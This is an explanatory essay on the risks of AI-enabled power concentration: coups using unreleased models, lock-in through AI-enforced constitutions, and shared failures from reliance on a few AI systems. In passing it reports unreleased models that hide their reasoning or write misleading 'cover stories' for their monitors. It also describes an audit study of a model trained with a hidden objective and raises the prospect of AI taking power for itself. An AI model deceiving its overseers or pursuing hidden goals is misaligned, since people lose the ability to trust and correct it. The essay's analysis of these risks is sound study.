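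The sources are anonymous, but public evidence supports part of what they describe. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It is less clear how large the gap is in the abilities that would matter for a coup, because outsiders can test only the released models.

The employees in this account fear what would happen if the model got out, and nobody is keeping it back to seize power. But keeping it back means that a few hundred or a few thousand people can use a system that no court, legislature or rival can. Some insiders think the companies should keep the strongest models and sell outsiders products built on them for science, mathematics and business. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even when that hurts its own interests.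 OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. Neither reply covers who inside the company may use the strongest model, and for what.

The reports also suggest an obstacle for anyone planning a coup. A commenter on the article by Davidson and colleagues objected that coup leaders would have to trust AI that might take power for itself. If the companies' best engineers struggle to contain these models, relying on them would be a huge risk. That risk would probably deter a cautious plotter, but it would do less to deter one who was overconfident or who thought a rival was about to attempt a coup.

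### Estimates of the risk

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Forethought's newsletter published the piece, by a pseudonymous author, on 26 November 2026.

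Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that rely on a company leader alone seem to make up about 8 percentage points. These are less likely, in nonplus's view, mainly because governments can notice when a company is growing too strong and step in.

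The 23% estimate combines overall gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose inconsistencies, but it doesn't add any data. Small changes in the inputs can also change the result a lot. For example, suppose a route requires four things to happen. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the route has a 6% chance of succeeding. At 60% each, the chance is 13%, and at 40% it is under 3%. Hardly anyone can tell a 50% chance from a 60% chance for events that have never happened, yet that difference roughly doubles the answer. nonplus gives wide ranges for this reason, and 23% is no more precise than "possible, and more likely than most people would accept".

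The 23% estimate applies only if superintelligence arrives and alignment is solved. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that alignment is solved if it arrives, would get about 7% for this kind of outcome by multiplying the three numbers, plus whatever risk remains if alignment is only partly solved. The cut-off of 25 people is also somewhat arbitrary, since a junta of 40 would fall outside the estimate but have almost the same effect on everyone else.

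Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They rated the centralisation of power among the five most severe. It was also one of five risks that they gave more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce it.

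"Catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage such as authoritarian lock-in. The financial threshold is lower than Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single recent quarter. The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of reaching catastrophe even with precautions, perhaps partly because that threshold is so low. Experts rating the same risk may also have had quite different events in mind. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

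The survey doesn't confirm the 23%, because it covers five years instead of a century and most of the outcomes it counts as catastrophes would leave far more than 25 people in charge. It does show that concern about concentrated power extends well beyond Forethought. The experts answered about a year before the reports of powerful unreleased models, and they might answer differently now.

### Who would resist?

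Almost everyone has a reason to oppose a small group that tries to take control, including most people who are powerful today. 80,000 Hours, which considers the problem among the world's most pressing, expects them to "fight tooth and nail". They would also have considerable leverage, because an AI company that tried to overpower its government would need electricity, chips and, in most cases, rented data centres that the owner could switch off. Rival companies with similar models could help the government detect what was happening, though this doesn't settle how well rivalry works as a check in general.

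This is a good argument against a coup by a company acting alone, and it is essentially why nonplus considers that route unlikely. The argument is weaker when the plotter already runs the government, because the police, army and intelligence agencies are best able to stop a company and they normally answer to the head of government. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's article, thought it more likely that the state would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, leaving the executive branch to decide what values their models have. Even if a government did this sincerely to prevent a corporate takeover, it could end up with the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

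Taking over one country would also leave nearly two hundred others independent, some of them with nuclear weapons. No institution today makes all the important decisions in the world, so a group that carried out a successful coup could still be far from controlling the future. Davidson and colleagues reply that the best route to ruling the world might be to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI and expand from there. Whether that would work depends heavily on how far ahead the country was, and so on the same uncertain estimates of leads and doubling times.

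If AI progress is slow, with no intelligence explosion or one that fizzles out, competitors will catch up with whoever is ahead, and a small group is unlikely to gain an overwhelming advantage. Slow progress is weaker protection against a president who seizes power with machines loyal to him. He needs only enough drones and surveillance systems to control the capital city, and an army might buy those over ten years without any sudden leap in AI. Armies will probably be careful about systems that could turn on their own government, but they may be less careful during a war or an arms race that seems to be leading to one.

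Attempts to prevent a seizure of power could also make things worse. Cotra considers keeping several companies equally capable so that none could dominate, but points out that this would be difficult to engineer and that a closer race would leave each company less time to make its systems safe. A regulator with full access to every company's models could itself become the most powerful body in the country. 80,000 Hours thinks that badly executed plans could backfire, and advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly. The danger of backfiring is a reason to prefer measures that would be useful even if nobody attempts a coup, such as better security inside the companies. It is a weaker reason to wait, because people who already hold exclusive power could remove safeguards that got in their way.

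### Law-following AI, audits and sales

Cotra suggests requiring companies to train their models to put obeying the law ahead of obeying the company. The companies would also need internal controls so that nobody, including the chief executive, could secretly train a model to do otherwise. A law-following system would refuse to help its owner rig an election or attack a parliament, much as the Soviet troops refused in 1991. Ideally it would be more dependable than soldiers, because every copy would refuse, without the fear of a court martial that can make soldiers comply.

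AI systems that follow the law may not stop a coup, because people often disagree about what the law requires while a coup is happening. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took until April 2025 to rule that Yoon had violated the constitution. An AI system guarding the National Assembly would have had minutes to judge whether its orders were legal. Developers could partly avoid this problem by giving models a few simple rules that apply whatever a president's lawyers say, such as never using force to keep legislators from voting. But a leader with a loyal majority can change the law before giving the orders. In an autocracy, the law may already give the ruler nearly unlimited power. Law-following AI therefore offers little protection against an autocracy that overtakes the democracies, which is one of the two largest routes in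 nonplus's estimate.

Somebody would also have to check that a model really puts the law first. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth, which failed, was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. This suggests that outside auditors can find hidden loyalties, but probably only if companies let them examine far more than a customer sees. The test was also fairly easy, because the training data contained clues that a careful conspirator would try to remove. The models of late 2026 may be harder to audit. Mills's sources described some that hide their reasoning entirely or write misleading "cover stories" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

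American policy has so far left audits to the companies. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, and President Trump signed it too. In a sharply critical opinion piece, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) points out that the commitment assigns auditing to each company's own board and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. A board might well catch a rogue employee, but it is a poor safeguard against a chief executive who controls it or a president who is working with the company.

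Cotra's other proposal is to make companies sell any model they use internally. Rivals, journalists and government agencies could then buy the same capabilities, and no company could secretly build a lead. Like the first proposal, it would need an outside body to verify that companies comply. It also conflicts with the fears of the employees Mills spoke to, who worry that the strongest models are too dangerous to sell to anyone who can pay.

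A compromise would be to delay general sale until a model has passed safety tests. A longer delay would let the company's own models get further ahead of those its customers use. After 13 weeks of testing, the company's models would be twice as capable as its customers' if capability doubled every 13 weeks, but about 90 times as capable if it doubled every two weeks. During very fast progress, the rule would do little to limit the company's advantage unless some outsiders, such as courts, legislatures and independent auditors, could use the model during testing.

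## Whether concentrated control could become permanent

No ruler has ever kept power permanently, but some researchers think AI could make this possible for a small group that used it to take power. They worry about lock-in, a state of affairs so entrenched that nobody can reverse it from within. People living under such an order might never be able to correct its mistakes.

### What counts as lock-in

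An arrangement can last a long time without being locked in. Monte Albán remained the main city of its valley for 1,300 years, but its people could have left or changed its government at any time. Path dependence isn't enough for lock-in either. Path-dependent outcomes follow from an earlier event that could easily have gone differently, and many of them can be reversed. Swedes drove on the left by old custom until 1967, when the government moved all traffic to the right overnight.

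A political system that lasts because people support it can look locked in from the outside. The Swiss have had a federal constitution since 1848, but they often amend it by referendum. Whether a system is locked in depends on whether most citizens could change it if they wanted to, and also on whether anyone could come to want a change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a regime that would be locked in even though a majority could vote to change it. The regime would design most of its population, whether AI systems or biological children, to approve of it, so it could win every vote and would need no secret police.

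MacAskill doubts that lock-in should mean a state nobody can leave, because a ruler might be able to change everything but never choose to. He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly the same as advanced AI.) They call a feature of the world locked in from the moment its long-run future becomes much less uncertain. On this definition, lock-in comes in degrees and doesn't require a ruler. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which institutions influence users, users influence AI systems, and AI systems influence institutions. Values in the model can settle on a consensus that is bad for most or even all groups, and the loop makes that consensus hard to escape.

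### What has ended regimes so far

Every ruler eventually dies, but the regime often survives. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, separate the fall of a leader from the end of a regime, because someone from the same ruling group often takes over. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *When Dictators Die* (2016), studied the 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived through the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after coups and other kinds of exit, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. Part of the difference is probably that rulers who died in office had had more time to get rid of rivals. Good Authority reports that they had served 16 years on average, compared with seven for the others.

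A ruler's death more often changes what a regime does than ends the regime. The Communist Party kept control of China when Mao died in 1976, but within a few years his successors were dismantling his economic system. An immortal ruler would remove this source of change. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A mortal ruler could get some of the same effect by leaving behind AI systems that kept following the ruler's instructions.

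Dictators have had more to fear from the elites who share power with them than from the masses. In Svolik's (2012) data on dictators who served between 1946 and 2008, about two-thirds lost power by unconstitutional means, and insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those. AI could replace these insiders, as Stead and Hobbs point out, and its loyalty would be easier to maintain than a general's. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a regime could store a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

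Revolts would be harder if machines did the work that strikers could once withhold. Stead and Hobbs also describe a society that depends on AI for its basic functions. If the regime controls the systems that deliver food and medicine, rebels may be unable to shut those systems down even if they could win.

Foreign rivals are probably the hardest threat to remove. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), points out that societies with extremely advanced technology could still attack one another. He suggests this could stop if one country got so far ahead that it faced no rivals, if the great powers divided up territory under agreements they could enforce, or if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks the last is plausible for settlements around other stars, where whoever arrived first might keep everything indefinitely.

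Regimes have also changed because new generations had different values from their parents. A regime that could choose the values of AI systems, and eventually of children, could prevent this. People might also make their own beliefs permanent. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who chooses to become so certain that no evidence could ever change their mind.

### A constitution that enforces itself

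The central mechanism in *AGI and Lock-in* would let a dominant government entrench a constitution without an immortal dictator. As MacAskill summarises it, the government would first train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then put this AI in charge of the country, or build every military and police system to obey the constitution and consult the AI in disputes. It would store copies of the AI in several places so no single disaster could destroy them all. The enforcing systems would change as they learned, so the government would regularly reload the original AI and have it check them. MacAskill compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton in person what the American constitution means.

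Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that institutions built this way could pursue a fixed set of values for at least millions of years, because repaired copies can preserve information for a very long time. This would also require specifying the values, building an AI that reliably holds them, and protecting it from every outside enemy. Nobody has yet achieved any of these, and accurate copying helps only to preserve an AI that already holds the values.

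### From decades to centuries

If a regime's yearly risk of ending stays constant, as in the simplest model of ancient states, small differences in that risk greatly change how long the regime is likely to last. At 2% a year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, and the median life is about 34 years. At 0.1%, the chance is 90% and the median life is about 690 years.

| Yearly risk of ending | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Median life |
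|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | practically 0 | 34 years |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 years |
| 0.3% | 74% | 5% | 230 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 690 years |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,900 years |

Whether AI could lower the risk this far depends on the cause it affects least. As a made-up example, suppose the 2% consists of 0.9 points from insiders, 0.4 from revolts, 0.3 from foreign rivals, and 0.2 each from succession and changing values. The median life would be only 77 years if AI eliminated every risk except insiders, and 230 years if it eliminated every risk except foreign rivals. A ruler with loyal machines and a hostile neighbour would therefore still be far from permanent.

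A regime that faces a constant risk of losing power will eventually lose it, so a regime can only be permanent if the risk keeps falling. MacAskill describes how this might happen, in a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to become secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. If each stage carries a 10% risk, the regime has a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would take 10,230 years. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the regime has about an 81% chance of never ending.

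A regime could become permanent in stages if its leaders only needed enough security to last until they could build the next safeguard. Its risk of ending would then fall over time, whereas in the historical data a state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries before levelling off. The decisive moment could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for a permanent regime.

### Few rulers, few values

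The harm from lock-in would depend on what gets locked in, and a small group is unlikely to have thought of everything that matters. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, describes an argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that societies benefit when some people develop unusual moral views. Most such views are mistaken, but a few are advances, such as those of the first people to oppose slavery. If one person in 10,000 holds such a view, a random group of ten has a 0.1% chance of including someone who does, while a random group of 10,000 has a 63% chance.

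A lone ruler may also never hear a good objection. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives the example of a dictator surrounded by yes-men who depend on the dictator for everything. Ten or a hundred powerful people with different outlooks could challenge one another as equals, provided they talked to each other. Dictators are also unlikely to be typical people, and MacAskill expects those who fight their way to the top to be more sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative and callous than average.

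Concentrated power also rules out bargains between people with different values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of a majority that wants a pleasant, familiar human society and a minority that wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If the majority took our galaxy and the minority took the rest of the universe, both would get nearly everything they wanted. A ruler from either group would have no need to bargain.

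Larger groups can also pay for things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person gets 1 unit of satisfaction from spending a unit of wealth on a private project, but only m units when anyone spends it on some shared good. If all N people put one unit into the shared good, each gives up 1 and gains mN, so the deal is worthwhile when

N > 1/m

If m is one-thousandth, the group needs more than 1,000 people. *The value of moral diversity* guesses that m could be anywhere from one to a millionth, which is one reason it puts the best number of powerful people between 10,000 and a million.

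That range is very uncertain. It depends partly on how many people would devote most of their resources to the right values after careful thought, which the same piece puts anywhere from one in four to one in a million. The model also assumes that powerful people differ as much as people picked at random, although a group that seized power together would probably be much more alike. The modelled benefits of sharing power level off beyond a million people, so the case for sharing it among eight billion has to rest mostly on other grounds, such as fairness. The model gives a much stronger reason to think that a hundred rulers with different backgrounds would be less dangerous than one.

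### The case for a wise few

Bargaining between people with different values can also lead to threats. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. Bob is worse off whether or not he gives in, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer too. A single ruler with no rivals would not face such threats. If terrible outcomes matter more than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the benefits of diversity.

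A larger group is also more likely to include someone who wants to destroy things. *The value of moral diversity* lowers its estimate of the best group size to about 10,000 when it accounts for people who could single-handedly ruin the future. It considers them fairly unlikely to succeed, because others would probably see the danger coming. The calculation is the same as for a society in which one culprit is enough to cause a catastrophe, except that here the culprits already hold power.

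Large groups don't necessarily make wiser decisions than small ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly. People may also vote to show loyalty to a group instead of judging policies. A thoughtful ruler could protect the minority, act on slow problems that never decide elections, and stop rival countries from racing each other into danger. Someone who thinks the next few decades are exceptionally dangerous may reasonably prefer careful rulers now to a fairer arrangement that doesn't survive.

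Some lock-in may be desirable. Karnofsky finds the general idea frightening but accepts that permanently protecting human rights could be good. MacAskill observes that people in power may think it reckless to leave their values unprotected, since a fascist government might later come to power.

A simple model helps to show when locking something in is a good bet. Suppose a free society replaces a good rule with a bad one with probability e per century, and corrects a bad rule with probability r per century. Over a very long time, it has the good rule for a share of centuries equal to

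r / (r + e)

If e is 10% and r is 40%, the share is 80%, so fixing a rule permanently does better on average only if people can be more than 80% sure that it is right. They can easily be that sure about a ban on slavery, but almost certainly not about a complete account of how everyone should live. Someone who thinks free societies correct mistakes at the same rate as they make them would set the threshold at 50%, which is much more favourable to permanent rules.

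Two societies can have the same average but face very different risks. The free society spends about one century in five with the bad rule, while the other has a one in five chance of being stuck with it forever. People who want to avoid a permanent disaster should demand more than 80% confidence before locking in a rule. They should also prefer to lock in narrow protections, which leave more room to discover that something else is wrong.

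### A good dictator, a fixed constitution and many closed states

A dictator who sincerely wanted everyone to flourish might end poverty and threats between factions, and ask for criticism every day. This could be better than many futures with shared power. But the critics would depend on the dictator for their jobs, so some mistakes would probably go unmentioned. In her interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argued that even an "enlightened welfare state" under a small group would be much less good than a society with proper representation and debate.

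A good dictator who took seriously that they might be wrong would plan to hand over power. MacAskill agrees that a dictator could do this, so dictatorship doesn't guarantee lock-in. But there will always be a respectable reason to stay another ten years, such as an unfinished reform or an unreliable successor, and outsiders have no good way to tell beforehand which rulers would leave. The benefits of benevolent rule come mostly from what the ruler does in an emergency, and they don't require the ruler to be impossible to remove afterwards.

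A world constitution that nobody can amend doesn't depend on one person, and it works well if its contents are narrow and right. West Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, and few Germans regret this. But the American constitution of 1787 barred amendments before 1808 to the clause protecting the import of enslaved people. The drafters in both countries thought these provisions too important to leave to later majorities. The American restriction expired after about twenty years, but a constitution enforced by AI might have kept it in place forever.

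Even a permanent ban on slavery would need interpretation. Future people may have to decide whether it covers AI systems that might have feelings, a question no drafter in 2026 could settle with confidence. If an AI interpreted the ban as its drafters would have, it would preserve their blind spots along with their principles. Letting it improve on their answer would make it a kind of ruler whose decisions nobody could override.

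The last case is a world of two hundred states, each permanently closed to change but too well defended for the others to conquer. It keeps more variety than a single world government, and rulers could still bargain with each other. If people could emigrate, the states might have to compete for them, though a state that had designed its citizens to approve of it wouldn't lose many. A citizen of a cruel state who couldn't leave would get little benefit from the variety.

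The number of closed states would also tend to grow. Karnofsky notes that an open society keeps getting new opportunities to lock itself in, while a locked-in society may never open up again. If each open state has a 0.1% chance per year of closing permanently, about 63% of them will have closed after a thousand years. Having many states slows the worldwide loss of freedom but doesn't prevent it, unless the open states can help people in the closed ones.

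### Would it really last?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people who predict lock-in are too quick to infer unchanging values from immortality. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that cities, nations and firms can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, as do those of individual people. Owners also keep altering their software, even though it can be copied perfectly.

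In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson suggests that a world government might decay as old software does, with no competitor to force it to improve. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, parts that were once separate come to depend on one another, so each further change is harder. Eventually the owners discard the program and write a new one. Legal systems also become more tangled with age, and empires have always fallen.

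Stored copies would partly solve this problem, because a regime could restore its AI to the original state whenever it drifted. But an AI that enforced a constitution perfectly in 2040 might not understand the economy or weapons of 2140. Updating the AI might change its values, but without updates it might lose control. MacAskill replies that change will slow down once people have invented nearly everything there is to invent. Until then, the regime would have to keep updating its AI without ever making a serious mistake, and every copy would share any flaw in the original.

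The regime would also need an AI it could trust, and reported trouble containing unreleased models suggests that nobody can build one yet. This makes permanent human control less likely in the near future, but a ruler who handed an army to a disloyal AI might lock in the AI's goals instead.

Rulers might change too. A dictator who lived for five hundred years could become kinder, bored or paranoid, and might reopen questions that had seemed settled. Such a regime wouldn't meet Finnveden and his co-authors' definition of lock-in, because its long-run future would still be uncertain. But the people under it would have no more say than before.

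MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) suggests international limits on how populous any country can become, and perhaps centuries of reflection before humanity makes any irreversible choice. Hanson's most awkward objection is that a body strong enough to enforce this could itself become the permanent power it was meant to prevent. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. This is another argument for keeping permanent rules narrow and dividing their enforcement among several bodies.

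Karnofsky says he is "far from confident" about lock-in, and the claim that a regime could last for millions of years rests almost entirely on reasoning about machines that don't exist. Decay is a much weaker objection to the claim that a regime could last for several centuries. If the risk of collapse were 0.1% a year, half of such regimes would last for more than twenty generations. Decay also might not end a world government quickly. Many declining states in the past fell when a stronger neighbour took over, but a world government would have no neighbours and could keep getting worse for a long time before anything replaced it.

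## Shared failures when everyone relies on the same few systems

Concentrated control of AI can harm a society even if nobody abuses it. If most of a country's hospitals, banks and ministries use the same few models on the same few clouds, one fault can stop all of them on the same day, or lead all of them to make the same mistake without anyone noticing. Researchers call this uniformity a monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop. Adding more users or sellers doesn't reduce the risk unless they differ in the part that fails.

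### Fields, banks and thermostats

In the 1840s, much of Ireland lived on one variety of potato, the Lumper. Farmers grow potatoes from pieces of other potatoes, so the plants were nearly identical genetically, and almost all of them were vulnerable to the same blight. About a million people died in the famine that followed, partly because of how the British government responded.

Ecologists call the benefit of mixed planting an insurance effect because some species survive a drought that ruins others, as on Holling's African grasslands. David Tilman and John Downing found in 1994 that Minnesota grassland plots with more species lost less of their growth in a severe drought. Critics replied that fertiliser had reduced the number of species in many of the less diverse plots, and might also have made the remaining plants more vulnerable. In any case, the insurance depends on species responding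 differently to drought, so ten grasses with the same shallow roots would provide little of it.

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May applied similar reasoning to the 2008 financial crisis in *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems* (2011). Each bank had spread its money over many kinds of asset, but the others had done the same, so they all held much the same things. Suppose there are two kinds of loan, each of which independently loses between 0 and 100% of its value, with every figure equally likely. A bank fails if it loses more than 90% of its money. If one bank holds each kind, each has a 10% chance of failing, and both fail 1% of the time. If both banks split their money equally between the two kinds, each bank's chance of failing falls to 2%. But if one fails, the other does too, so the chance of both failing doubles from 1% to 2%.

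In 1956, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described the law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. A thermostat that can only switch on the heating can't cool a room in a heatwave. Chin and colleagues add that variety includes reaction time and reach, since the right response may come too late or in the wrong place. A hundred hospitals that all rely on one model may have no more ways to respond to a new disease than one hospital has. The law doesn't require many models, though, because one very capable model could have a wider range of responses than a hundred weak ones.

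### A better tool can make hiring worse

Monoculture is dangerous in a crisis, but it can also make ordinary decisions worse, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own staff or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

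Suppose there are three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary. A firm's own staff rank the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

If both firms use their own staff, the first firm to choose hires her 60% of the time. When it misses her, it has taken one of the ordinary applicants, so the second firm hires her if its staff ranked her first, or if they ranked her second behind the person who has gone. That happens 60% + 10% = 70% of the time. The chance that one of the firms hires her is therefore

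0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list and miss her whenever she is last. The chance that one of them hires her falls to 85%. Since the firms choose in random order, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

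A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. The two firms do best together when only one uses the algorithm, which gives them a 91% chance of hiring her.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, if two conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. Roughly, an independent second opinion must be worth having, and a firm must benefit when a rival that chooses before it uses a less accurate ranking. The losses in their examples are small, about 4% in one and about 0.2% in another with three firms. In one standard model of ranking the effect disappears, and in some cases a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking. A good enough algorithm also avoids the problem. In the example above, both firms would gain from sharing an algorithm that ranked the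 excellent applicant last less than 12% of the time.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture in that model doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Everyday losses from shared tools may therefore be modest. They would also be hard to detect, because each firm would see the algorithm outperform its own staff.

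### How often models make the same mistakes

Firms that buy from different AI companies may still fail in the same way, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to about 12,000. When two models in the smaller group both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

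Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The test may explain some of this agreement. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models can be expected to agree more often than if they chose among them at random. Accurate models will also agree when the answer key is wrong. Still, an earlier analysis, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, including one on which they all chose the same wrong answer.

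Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real CVs for a simulated job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these people may have been poor candidates for any of the jobs.

Using similar models also had some benefits. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because they could choose among several offers. People who could send only a few applications were also at less of a disadvantage. Employers did best with the newest models, which were individually more accurate even though their errors were more alike.

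Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined a use where similarity matters more, in which one model checks another. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims with one kind of classifier but rose slightly with another.

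Under this formula, switching to a different supplier helps little. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they would both accept the same 4% if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.36 they would share 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce that only to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while the correlation stayed at 0.36 would reduce it to 4.2%. Choosing a more accurate checker can therefore help more than choosing one whose errors are less correlated.

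Adding more checkers soon stops helping too. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli which found that a panel of nine leading models carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. By a standard formula, n votes with an average correlation of ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Nine votes are worth two if the correlation is about 0.44. At 0.26 they would be worth almost three, but a hundred would be worth less than four.

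### Outages in 2025 and 2026

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages at about the same time. Errors began in Claude at about 13:23 UTC and in Grok at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT for 34 minutes, starting at 14:43.

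SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus sites, according to SpaceX's share filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic attributed Claude's outage to an infrastructure issue but didn't name a supplier. The Memphis outage is a plausible cause, but neither company has confirmed the link.

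The connection to ChatGPT is more speculative. ITPro reports a theory among users of X that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but OpenAI itself blamed the routing error. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google reported no incident. Amazon's cloud, Microsoft's cloud and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported no major failures at the time.

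Coincidence is an unlikely explanation for such an overlap, but far from an impossible one. According to the companies' own figures, reported in Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time over the previous 90 days and Claude's website 99.4%. If their failures were independent, both would be down together for about three minutes every 90 days, so a 34-minute overlap would happen roughly once in three years. It would be somewhat more common if both tended to fail at busy times of day. A company that kept ChatGPT as its backup for Claude could have lost both, whether or not the failures were linked.

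In October 2025, a fault in the automated system that directs traffic to an Amazon database in Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and the AI search service Perplexity. A month later, a configuration file that had grown too large crashed software across Cloudflare's network, and many people couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude even though the models were working.

Cloudflare (2026) also describes drone strikes on cloud infrastructure and nationwide internet shutdowns in Uganda and Iran, all in the first quarter of 2026. A national shutdown can cut people off from every foreign AI service, however many companies provide them. Someone with an open-weight model on a local machine could keep using it.

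IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that high-disruption days on AI platforms rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. These figures come from user complaints, which rise with the number of users as well as the number of faults. They don't measure how many faults had a shared cause.

Chip factories are another shared dependency, but a shutdown takes longer to affect AI users because existing chips keep working. After a strong earthquake in Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours. A war or blockade could disrupt production for far longer, and every company that needed new chips would face the shortage at once.

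### When banks use the same advice

Shared errors are especially dangerous in finance because one institution's response can worsen the others' position. If many funds sell the same shares because their models recommend it, the price falls, and the models may then recommend selling more. A strategy that would work for one fund can therefore do badly when many follow it, even without modern AI. In August 2007, several hedge funds with similar mathematical strategies lost heavily within days, probably because one large fund had started to sell.

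In December 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a report by its scientific advisers on whether features of AI create or amplify such threats (ESRB, *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, 2025). One of the report's topics is reliance on a small number of providers (Cyprus Mail, 2025). The advisers recommend a "thoughtful and measured" response, possibly including changes to prudential regulation, the rules that require banks to hold enough capital and ready cash.

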